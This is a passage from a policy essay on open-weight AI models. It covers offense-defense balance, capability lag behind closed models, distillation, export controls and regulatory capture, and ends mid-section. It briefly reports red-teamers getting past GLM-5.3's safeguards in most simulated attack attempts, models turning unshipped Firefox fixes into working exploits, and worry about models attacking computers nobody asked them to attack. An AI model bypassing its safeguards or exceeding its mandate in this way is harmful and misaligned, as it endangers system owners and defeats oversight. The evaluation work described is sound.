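In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) present simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. As both sides invest more, the balance in these models shifts towards the attacker at first and towards the defender later.

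In a hypothetical example, a program has ten serious flaws. Attackers and defenders search for them independently and with equal skill, and the attackers get in if they find any flaw the defenders have not fixed. Better AI makes both sides more likely to find each flaw.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attackers get in, if defenders fix every flaw they find | Attackers get in, if defenders fix only half of them in time |
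|---|---|---|
| 5% | 39% | 39% |
| 50% | 94% | 99% |
| 99% | 9% | over 99% |

When attackers and defenders are both bad at searching for flaws, the attackers often find nothing. When both are mediocre, the attackers will almost certainly find a flaw that the defenders missed. When both are excellent, the defenders find nearly every flaw, and the attackers fail as long as the fixes reach users. If half the fixes arrive late, every improvement in AI helps the attackers.

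The example unrealistically assumes that the two sides search independently. People who use the same released model will tend to find the same flaws, so whoever searches first has a large advantage. A developer can let defenders search first by giving them early access to the model, which is easier if it hasn't yet published the weights.

Shevlane and Dafoe explain why defenders have an unusual advantage in software. A programmer can often write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and millions of devices install it automatically. Attackers are also likely to find a flaw themselves, so keeping it secret doesn't protect anyone for long. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers have adopted the practice of disclosure from computer security without checking that these conditions hold elsewhere.

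They often don't hold in other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Defenders may have no remedy at all against some viruses. Decades of research have not produced a vaccine against HIV, for example.

Shevlane and Dafoe also argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a piece of knowledge but couldn't have discovered it. For biological weapons, this suggests a small group with some scientific training, since complete beginners may fail anyway and a large state has its own experts. The trial in Massachusetts recruited beginners, so it is weak evidence about the people for whom a release might matter most. In its post, METR calls for trials with experts, which would be much harder to run.

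### Amodei's reply to the letter

Amodei published his reply on Anthropic's website on 27 July 2026. Reports had suggested that US officials might stop American companies from using Chinese open models, and some people had accused Anthropic of wanting this to protect its own business. He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open weights, and called models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" because they cost users nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them.

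Misuse is the second of Amodei's two main worries, after authoritarian military power. He fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that the models themselves may have serious alignment problems. Attempts at such attacks already show up in the usage data of closed models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Amodei thinks open models may add to this risk because developers can't easily guard or withdraw them. But he says banning American businesses from using them would do nothing to reduce the risk, because people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

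He proposes three measures instead:

- Stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and act against smuggling.
- Deter industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's.
- Require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, covering cyberattacks, biology and alignment.

The first two are mainly meant to keep authoritarian governments behind, though he adds that restricting chips would also make it harder to train dangerous models beyond the reach of American law. The tests, his answer to misuse, would have to be global, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks it might, because a biological attack would threaten China too.

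Amodei agrees with much of the letter, including that open weights widen access to AI, strengthen competition for at least some uses and give customers more control. He disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while the defence would take years even in the best case. He points to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried covid vaccines into production.

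It is hard to dispute that defence is slow, because a country that already has a vaccine design must still test, manufacture and administer the vaccine. The claim that attack will be fast is a prediction about future models, and the laboratory trial gives it little support for beginners in 2025.

Besides developing vaccines, companies that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders. Scientists and AI executives signed a letter in June 2026 asking for stricter controls of this kind, according to enikos.gr. The UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, Hindustan Times reports. These measures could be in place before an attack, which would reduce the asymmetry.

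But vaccine makers and organisations that screen DNA don't need public weights, because there are relatively few of them and a developer could give each one access individually. A developer could hardly vet the thousands of organisations that maintain software. Hugging Face's use of an open model is a real example in favour of the letter's argument about defence in computer security, but even someone who accepts the argument there has much less reason to accept it in biology.

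Amodei says he doesn't want to ban open weights, and his proposals are consistent with that, but the signatories may not be satisfied. Under his testing rule, a closed model could pass with the help of its filters, while anyone testing an open model realistically would have to assume that strangers will remove its safeguards. The rule could therefore stop an open model and allow a closed one with identical abilities. For the most capable models, this might feel much like a ban, though it would be reasonable if the abilities were dangerous enough.

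### One permissive developer is enough

Each developer now decides for itself whether to release a model. *Beyond the Binary* notes that one company can publish, with minimal evaluation, a kind of model that another has judged too dangerous to release. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this kind of problem the *unilateralist's curse* in 2016. When any member of a group can act alone, the outcome depends on whoever is most inclined to act, even if everybody means well.

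Suppose several developers have built equivalent models that would be dangerous to release, and each developer has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging release acceptable. With *n* developers, the chance that all of them hold back is 0.95ⁿ. The chance of at least one release is therefore about 23% with five developers and 64% with 20. The risk grows even though each developer is as careful as before, because there are more opportunities for a mistake and one is enough, since the other developers can't recall the weights.

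This is awkward for anyone who wants to decentralise AI, since going from five capable developers to 20 is the kind of change they hope for.

If three of the five developers had to agree before anyone could release the model, the 23% would fall to about 0.1%. The same rule would also block some good releases. A harmless model that each developer has a 60% chance of approving is 99% likely to come out if any one of the five can release it, but only 68% likely if three must agree. However, developers who wrongly withhold a model can still change their minds, unlike those who wrongly release one.

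Assuming that developers make mistakes independently exaggerates the danger. They read the same research, hire from one another and run similar tests, so they will often make the same mistake. If they always did, the chance of a release would stay at 5% however many developers there were. Assuming that they are all equally careful understates the danger, because a single developer that favours openness on principle and has an even chance of releasing the model raises the overall risk above 50%.

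### From careful releases to watching everyone

A central authority with a veto over releases would break the curse, and Bostrom has worked out where the argument for central control leads. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if anybody could have made them at home from ordinary materials. They turned out to need rare materials and large facilities, but nobody knew that before doing the physics.

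Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, devastation becomes almost certain unless the world changes in fundamental ways. At present, states can't reliably prevent individuals from committing crimes, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives are so varied that a few would destroy a great deal if they could. If 100 million people could run a model capable of starting a pandemic, and one in a million wanted to start one, there would be 100 attackers, and police who stopped 99 of them would still not have prevented a pandemic.

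The amount of control needed would depend on how many people could build or run such a model. As long as training costs billions of dollars, an authority could supervise the few organisations that can afford it. If training became cheap, the authority would have to monitor many more. Once the weights of a dangerous model were in circulation, it might have to watch everyone in the world with a suitable computer. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officials step in when somebody appears to be building a weapon. He says a vulnerable world might need such a system but doesn't recommend introducing it now, and he acknowledges that it could strengthen a despot.

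His critics see that as the decisive objection. Whoever ran the system could identify every dissident, journalist and disloyal officer, and because AI would do the watching, they would need few people who might refuse to take part. If some people are willing to destroy the world, others will certainly want to rule it, and they are more likely than most to seek control of the system. A tyranny with that much information might be as hard to undo as a catastrophe.

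The objection doesn't make a black ball any less dangerous, so the two risks have to be compared. If universal surveillance would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 2%, someone who considers permanent tyranny just as bad should accept the surveillance only if it added less than eight percentage points to the chance of tyranny. Nobody has reliable figures for either risk. But the comparison favours supervising a few developers over watching everyone, as long as that is enough, because it covers far fewer people and gives the supervisor much less power to abuse.

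In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (April 2026), Gomes argues that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, demand will move to informal channels, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western regulation. The restrictions might then reduce what regulators can see by more than they reduce the risk. As evidence, Gomes cites the smuggling networks that formed in response to American export controls on chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% knew or suspected that employees were using AI tools their organisation had prohibited.

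This is a good argument against banning the use of models that are already public, and Gomes and Amodei agree on that point. It is less convincing as an argument for releasing new ones. An employee can secretly use a prohibited chatbot because it is already available. If a developer keeps a model's weights private, outsiders can't run the model in secret unless someone steals the weights or another developer publishes something similar. Regulators also see little of what people do with open models at home, so they have little oversight to lose there.

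Gomes would keep the models open and put the controls into the chips, which would produce tamper-proof records of large training runs and connect periodically to an oversight body. Like Buterin's plan for chips that need weekly signatures, this would avoid a choice between secret models and unrestricted ones, but it would require giving somebody authority over the hardware that all models run on.

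## How far open release spreads capability

Publishing a model's weights spreads only the capability that model has. If the best open-weight model were years behind the best closed one, releasing it would do little to check whoever controlled the closed model, and probably little to help attackers. Researchers measure this *capability lag* as the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model matching it.

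### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, measures how far open-weight models lag behind the best models of any kind. It compares them on a single score that combines many benchmarks (standard tests). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

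The rule is generous to open models. Epoch recalculates the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older closed one in at least 5% of these recalculations. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. Both scores are uncertain by several points, so the rule may count Kimi as having caught up. If the open model's score must be higher outright, the average lag grows to six months.

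The change from three months to four is weak evidence that open models are falling behind, because the first figure averages almost three years and the second covers only five months and a handful of releases. The lag also grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. He used a different index and mostly reported the lag on release day, when it is shortest, so his figures should look better for open models than Epoch's average. For Kimi K3 he found a lag of 95 days, which, counting back from 27 July, gives 23 April, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.5. His older figures, 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025, show no obvious trend.

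Open models tend to lag further behind closed ones on tests that developers can't prepare for. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report for DeepSeek V4 Pro with its own set. The model was about as good as two-month-old closed models on DeepSeek's benchmarks, but on CAISI's it was close to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The results differ most on private tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems in a public mathematics contest, against 100% for GPT-5.5, but it scored 44% against 78% on an unpublished test of translating programs between programming languages. An American agency has some interest in finding an American lead, though CAISI says it committed to its tests in advance.

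*How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, likewise estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosts, which may serve a slightly worse version than the developer would.

None of these comparisons includes models that companies use only internally. Open models therefore lag the best existing model by more than any of the published figures, and outsiders can't measure how much more.

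Researchers measure open models' lag in hacking ability separately because defenders can use that time to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on these as the best closed models of four months earlier. The second is an attack on a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as a closed model almost seven months older. The institute therefore puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

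How far Kimi K3 lags behind the leading closed models depends heavily on the task. When it appeared in July, it beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website) in tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint test of its hacking ability. Kimi K3 was given 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, while the leading closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. In the multi-step attack test "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, although it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

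*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on Epoch's index of hacking ability. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) point out that GLM-5.3 can build complete attacks on its own, which no model could do before Claude Mythos Preview, announced five months earlier. They also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic sells a competing product, but its claim about complete attacks is compatible with Barry's figure, since GLM-5.3 may share this ability with Mythos Preview without being as good at it.

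| Open-weight model | Measure | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best available, January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter rule | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General, with some private tests | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Kimi K3 | General index | 95 days at release | Raschka |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
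| Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 64 days at release | Raschka |

The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), puts the lag at 3 to 12 months depending on the capability. A single number would overstate how closely the tests agree.

### What a lag in months can hide

Suppose some measure of capability doubles every *D* months, and the best open model is now where the leader was *L* months ago. Since then the leader's capability has doubled *L/D* times, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(*L/D*).

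If both the lag and the doubling time are four months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2. If the lag stays at four months but the doubling time falls to two months, the factor is 4, and at one month it is 16. A feedback loop in AI research could shorten the doubling time in this way without changing the lag, so tracking the lag alone would miss the leader's growing advantage. The absolute difference grows even if the doubling time stays at four months. A leader that can complete 16-hour tasks when the follower manages 8-hour ones is 8 hours ahead, and four months later, when they can complete 32-hour and 16-hour tasks, the difference is 16 hours.

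These doubling times are only an illustration, and many indexes (including Epoch's) have no natural zero, so it makes no sense to say a score has doubled. On CAISI's scale, however, each 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so a gap in scores can be converted into success rates. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, released one day later, scored 800. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12.5. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task where DeepSeek's model succeeds half the time, and about 58% of the time on one where DeepSeek's model succeeds 10% of the time.

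None of this measures power. A model that is twice as good at programming does not give its owner twice as much political or military power. Even a small advantage might be decisive if two sides are racing to find the same software flaw, but someone who only needs a competent translation might get no benefit from a much better model.

For many purposes, a model only has to be good enough, however far ahead the leader may be. RedMonk, a firm of technology analysts, uses closed models from November 2025 as one marker of "good enough" for practical work, and thinks open models reached that level in April 2026, or by July at the latest, according to the Japanese news site @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026). That level can be enough for a business that wants to leave its supplier, and also for a criminal. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned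 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. People running the old version of Firefox were vulnerable to these attacks whether or not better closed models existed.

An opposition movement facing a government with the best models cares about the gap between those models and open ones. A lag of several months can therefore be too long to reassure someone who wants open models to hold a government in check, even when it is short enough to worry a security official.

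### From chips to customers

Open weights come late in a long supply chain whose early stages have very few suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture almost all the leading AI processors, most of which Nvidia designs. Most customers rent computing power instead of buying it. Synergy Research Group estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google received more than 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, though that figure covers all cloud computing, not only AI. Publishing a model's weights does not reduce this concentration, and may bring these companies more business.

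The next stage is training, which Epoch AI estimates took about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its estimates for closed models are rougher, but they put GPT-5 at about seven times as many and xAI's Grok 4 at about 50 times as many. If CAISI is right that DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly equals GPT-5, then DeepSeek matched OpenAI's result eight months later with about a seventh of the computation. This is encouraging for anyone who wants more developers near the frontier, though less so for anyone who wants them at it, since even a seventh of GPT-5's computation is more than most universities can afford.

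Someone who downloads a finished model avoids that expense but inherits the developer's choices. Slater and Masiello (2023), in *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from 'Big Tech'?*, contrast this with ordinary open-source software, where a programmer can rewrite any line. People can fine-tune a downloaded model, but its original training limits what they can turn it into.

Open weights most affect the business of running models, because many companies can sell access to the same model and competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing. AISI compared prices for one run of its simulated attack, which uses up to 100 million tokens. At the developers' advertised rates, a run cost about $85 with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far in the attack as the older Claude model, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse. On short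 tasks that GLM-5.2 and the newer Claude model both solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and the Claude model $15.17.

Few people can afford the hardware to run the largest models. If a chip costs $30,000, the 64 that Moonshot reportedly recommends for serving Kimi K3 would cost $1.9 million before servers, electricity and staff. A ministry or a large company could pay that, but most small firms, newspapers and campaign groups would have to rent hardware. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models released no more than a year earlier. A household can therefore run its own model if it accepts that lag behind the frontier.

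Customers are at the end of the chain, and a free alternative doesn't guarantee that they will spread out across suppliers. Slater and Masiello cite two older examples. Firefox is open source and gave people a real choice of browser, yet a few companies still dominate the market. Android is open source too, but Google controls much of its development, and governments have brought antitrust cases over the services around it. Slater and Masiello thought AI markets might likewise concentrate around services built on open models. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face is consistent with that.

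### Who makes open models, and who uses them

RedMonk counts 51% of the 96 models it tracks as open in some form. @IT reports that the largest and most capable open models come almost entirely from China, with a few American exceptions such as Nvidia's Nemotron. Amazon's Ergo has since become another exception. Raschka estimates that in December 2026 Ergo led American open-weight models, 177 days behind the closed frontier, while Kimi K3.1 Pro led the Chinese ones, 93 days behind.

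OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes requests to many different models. Chinese models' share of business use there rose from 4.5% of tokens at the start of 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to a report from the Swiss Institute of Artificial Intelligence that RedMonk cites. The figure is a poor guide to the whole market. It leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and people who use a marketplace are the most likely to shop around for a low price. Counting tokens also favours cheap models, because customers can afford to use more of them. Some Chinese models are closed, so the figure doesn't measure the use of open models alone.

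*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think that open models are nonetheless being put to serious use. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, the model that caused a stir in January 2025. (This is surely an exaggeration.) But they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion.

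Much of the world's best open AI comes from Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, all of which receive support from Chinese state funds, @IT reports, so it seems strange to call this decentralisation. Yet a user of Kimi K3 depends on Moonshot much less than a user of Claude depends on Anthropic, because Moonshot can't take back the copy. The user still depends on someone releasing the next model. If the Chinese developers stopped publishing for a year and nobody else filled the gap, a four-month lag would become 16 months. With capability doubling every four months, the leader's advantage would grow from a factor of 2 to a factor of 16.

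The supply of open models already shows signs of being less dependable than it looks. Moonshot imposed stricter terms on Kimi K3 than on its predecessor. Alibaba published a small version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a permissive licence but restricted commercial use of the large one. RedMonk finds that developers are taking longer to publish weights after announcing a model, increasingly for commercial reasons. The Chinese government could presumably end Chinese releases with an order.

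Raschka's December figures imply that American users' lag would roughly double, from three months to six, if they could use only American open models. A broad ban on Chinese models would therefore make American customers more dependent on closed American developers, at least until companies like Amazon and Meta catch up.

Open weights have spread the ability to run and adapt capable models much more than the ability to build them. That gain would be more secure if more suppliers, in more countries, released good open models.

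### Distillation

Capability also spreads when a developer publishes nothing. In *distillation*, one model (the student) learns from the outputs of another (the teacher). The student's developer writes many questions and tasks, sends them to the teacher, discards wrong or useless answers, and trains the student to reproduce the rest. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make small, cheap versions of large ones, but doing it with a competitor's model is disputed.

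Distillation, or training a student model on a stronger model's answers, can be a bargain. Ten million answers of 2,000 tokens each come to 20 billion tokens, which would cost $300,000 at an assumed price of $15 per million tokens. The student's developer still needs a strong model to start from and has to pay for training, but avoids much of the trial and error that went into producing good answers.

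In late July 2026, the White House stepped up its accusations that Chinese companies had illicitly distilled American models, and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. According to @IT, Kimi K3's weights had appeared less than a week earlier. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes the accusation as one of stealing American research, but the law is less clear than that suggests. Developers accuse distillers of breaking their terms of service rather than infringing copyright, according to @IT, because lawyers disagree about how copyright applies to models.

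An accusation also doesn't show how much of a model's ability came from distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's uneven results, in particular why it is so much weaker at exploiting software flaws. Closed models may refuse most requests for working attacks, leaving a model trained on their answers with few examples to learn from. But Moonshot may instead have trained Kimi K3 less on hacking than on building websites, which would produce the same pattern.

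If distillation is important, it helps explain why the lag has stayed within months. A follower that learns from the leader's public model will improve whenever the leader releases a better one, but it can't start learning from that model until the leader sells access. A company that kept its best model for internal use would prevent this, so a steady lag behind public models is poor evidence that followers could keep up with a secret one.

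Measures to prevent distillation also burden people who never distil anything. A provider has to watch for suspicious patterns of use, and it may hide the model's reasoning or limit how much anyone can ask. Anthropic's hidden restrictions on AI researchers earlier in the year, which it withdrew after complaints, show how such a policy can hinder legitimate work. This is a concern for anyone who values outside inspection of closed models, even if they have no sympathy for the distillers.

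### What export controls might do

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. Supporters expect the controls to slow Chinese developers by limiting the size of their training runs and the number of experiments they can try beforehand. Distillation weakens the limit on training runs, because a developer can train on answers bought from an American model instead of doing some of the computing. This is why Amodei and others ask for chip controls and measures against distillation together.

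In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports hearing a further argument from several people in Washington, that a larger lead over China would let American companies slow down and be careful. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and the proposed policies seemed to imply that larger is always better. If no lead is ever enough, the controls can't produce the caution that supporters promise. Qian notes that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models behind over the past year, yet people kept describing China as catching up or about to win.

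We can't tell from the lag alone whether the controls work. Chinese models have stayed months behind and used less computation, as the supporters would predict. But they might have stayed behind anyway, since the American companies started earlier and spend more, and we don't know how long the lag would be if Nvidia could sell freely. The controls also haven't prevented Chinese developers from producing the best open-weight models in the world.

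Anyone who favours both chip controls and open models faces a difficulty as long as the leading open models are Chinese, because a policy that holds back Chinese developers also holds back the models that everyone else can download. Amodei can accept this, since authoritarian governments are his main worry. Someone who relies on open models as the main check on American companies would have to want either looser controls or a much stronger supply of open models from outside China.

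### Training on scattered computers

Many people could pool their computers to train a model together, without relying on either the chip companies' largest customers or the Chinese laboratories. Howard hoped volunteers might do this with their gaming machines. The main obstacle is communication between the computers.

In an ordinary training run, thousands of chips each process different text and calculate how the model's weights should change. They combine their results after every step so that they all continue with the same model. This is practical inside a data centre, where very fast cables connect the chips, but not over the internet. For a model of 72 billion weights, at two bytes each, one full exchange means sending 144 gigabytes, which takes 3.2 hours over a connection of 100 megabits per second. A run of 100,000 steps would spend more than 36 years just sending data.

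In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites average their changes. Exchanging results only every 500 steps cuts the 36 years to about 27 days, and compressing the changes saves more time. The organisers also have to cope with participants who drop out, or who send false results to sabotage the model or collect an unearned reward.

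Distributed training works on a modest scale. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect and its partners used computers on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on a trillion tokens. Covenant-72B, which its developers presented in 2026 as the largest run of its kind, has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight per token, so Covenant-72B needed about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. That is about a twentieth of Epoch's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro and a thousandth of its estimate for Grok 4.

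A factor of 20 doesn't look impossible to close, but the frontier is also moving. Participants also need better equipment than Howard imagined. In the basic method, every site holds a full copy of the model, and training a 72-billion-weight model takes far more memory than a gaming card has. Contributors are therefore likely to be people who own or rent servers with data-centre chips, probably Nvidia's.

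Even so, if training were spread across many sites, a government or a cloud company would find it harder to stop a project by closing one of them. The kind of hardware oversight that Gomes and Buterin propose would also be harder to enforce, which is worrying if the model is dangerous. And large developers can use the same methods to join their own data centres into a single, much bigger computer.

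## How warnings of danger could serve the firms that give them

Chip controls, action against distillation and safety tests for open models would all make life harder for Anthropic's competitors. Amodei gives other reasons for wanting them, and many of his critics don't believe him. People who say that warnings about AI serve the companies that give them may mean any of three things:

1. Capture: the warnings bring in rules that shut out rivals.
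2. Advertising: the warnings tell buyers and investors how powerful the product is.
3. Distraction: warnings about distant dangers draw attention away from harm that AI companies are doing now.

### Who makes each accusation

Supporters of open models mostly accuse closed developers of trying to capture regulators. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm backs AI start-ups, made this accusation in *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. That October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open source. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of this by name.

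The Trump administration took up the idea. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice-President Vance suggested that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. In October Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar", accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei on relationship repair tour in DC*. But in May he had called uncontrollable superintelligence and widespread job losses "legitimate things to worry about", though he thought Anthropic was hyping them far beyond the evidence, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

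The accusation that AI firms' warnings are advertising predates ChatGPT. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused it of hyping the model and spreading fear. Quartz wrote that an essay Amodei published in January 2026 also read as a "positioning statement". He published another in September, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers took it for a marketing ploy.

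Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, and the philosopher Émile Torres criticise such warnings as a distraction. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), they argue that companies trying to build human-level AI use the language of safety and of benefiting humanity to evade accountability for systems that already hurt marginalised people. They want researchers to abandon all-purpose systems and build tools for defined tasks, which can be tested properly. Sacks and Andreessen would strongly oppose this, so it is a mistake to treat all these critics as making the same case.

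The accusations of capture and advertising can also conflict. The investor Gavin Baker complained in August 2026 that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI, a factor in local opposition to data centres, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. If Baker is right, the warnings are bad advertising. Whether a warning works as advertising depends largely on the danger it describes. A bank might be impressed to hear that a model can find flaws in any program, but much less impressed that it may attack computers nobody asked it to attack. Amodei's September essay is largely about the latter.

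Anthropic's newly listed shares rose about 8% in early trading after he published a sequel on 30 November (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*, citing Reuters). The rise is compatible with the advertising theory, but it covers only one morning, and investors may have liked the caution more than the warnings of danger.

In survey experiments with 10,800 people, published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risks from AI did not make people less worried about its immediate harms. In 2026 the two kinds of worry seem to have merged. The writer Jasmine Sun, in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, described populist anger about data centres combining with fear of misaligned agents to produce one large movement for regulation. Legislators could still be distracted, because they have limited time and may spend it on a bill about superintelligence instead of one about, say, automated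 decisions on welfare benefits.

### How a rule can profit the firms it binds

The standard theory of capture comes from the economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He treated regulation as something an industry can buy from politicians, who need votes and money. A government can subsidise an industry, keep out new firms, restrict substitutes for its products, or fix its prices. A rule that adds a few dollars to each customer's bills may be worth billions to a handful of firms, so the firms lobby hard for it while most customers never hear of it. Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

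One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because lorries were taking their freight. The limits did tend to be lower in states where railways carried goods over short distances, where lorries competed best. In AI, start-ups would be the new firms to keep out and open-weight models would be the substitutes to restrict.

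President Trump, responding to Amodei's September essay, asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that Stigler had addressed this question about 50 years earlier, arguing that they often seek regulation, but the kind that makes them money. His theory doesn't explain all regulation. Companies fight much of the regulation they face, and around 1980 the United States removed controls on airlines and trucking that many of the regulated firms wanted to keep.

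Stigler's account also leaves out people who want a rule because they think it is right. The economist Bruce Yandle added them in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers supported the same laws because people who wanted a drink while the shops were shut had to buy it from them. A politician could please both groups by voting for the laws and cite only the Baptists' reasons. Andreessen used the comparison in 2023, casting people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and chief executives who would profit from regulation as the bootleggers.

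Yandle's story suggests checking whom the wording of a rule covers, though it doesn't show whether drinking on Sundays was harmful. A bootlegger wants a ban that covers the shops but not him, while a consistent Baptist wants one that covers both. By this test, the closest thing to a Baptist law is the bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI, reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. It would restrict Anthropic as much as anyone else, and Amodei opposes a ban.

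Lobbying for a law is only one way to influence policy. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry influences it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which questions policymakers consider, and 13 mentioned advocacy. Ten mentioned influence over academics, for instance through funding, and nine mentioned control over information. Seven mentioned influence through the media, and seven mentioned the deference that high-status companies enjoy.

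The experts mainly feared that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily over others. This is awkward for Sacks, because a company can capture a government by persuading it to do nothing, and the people best placed to do that aren't necessarily the ones who talk about danger.

### Who can afford to comply

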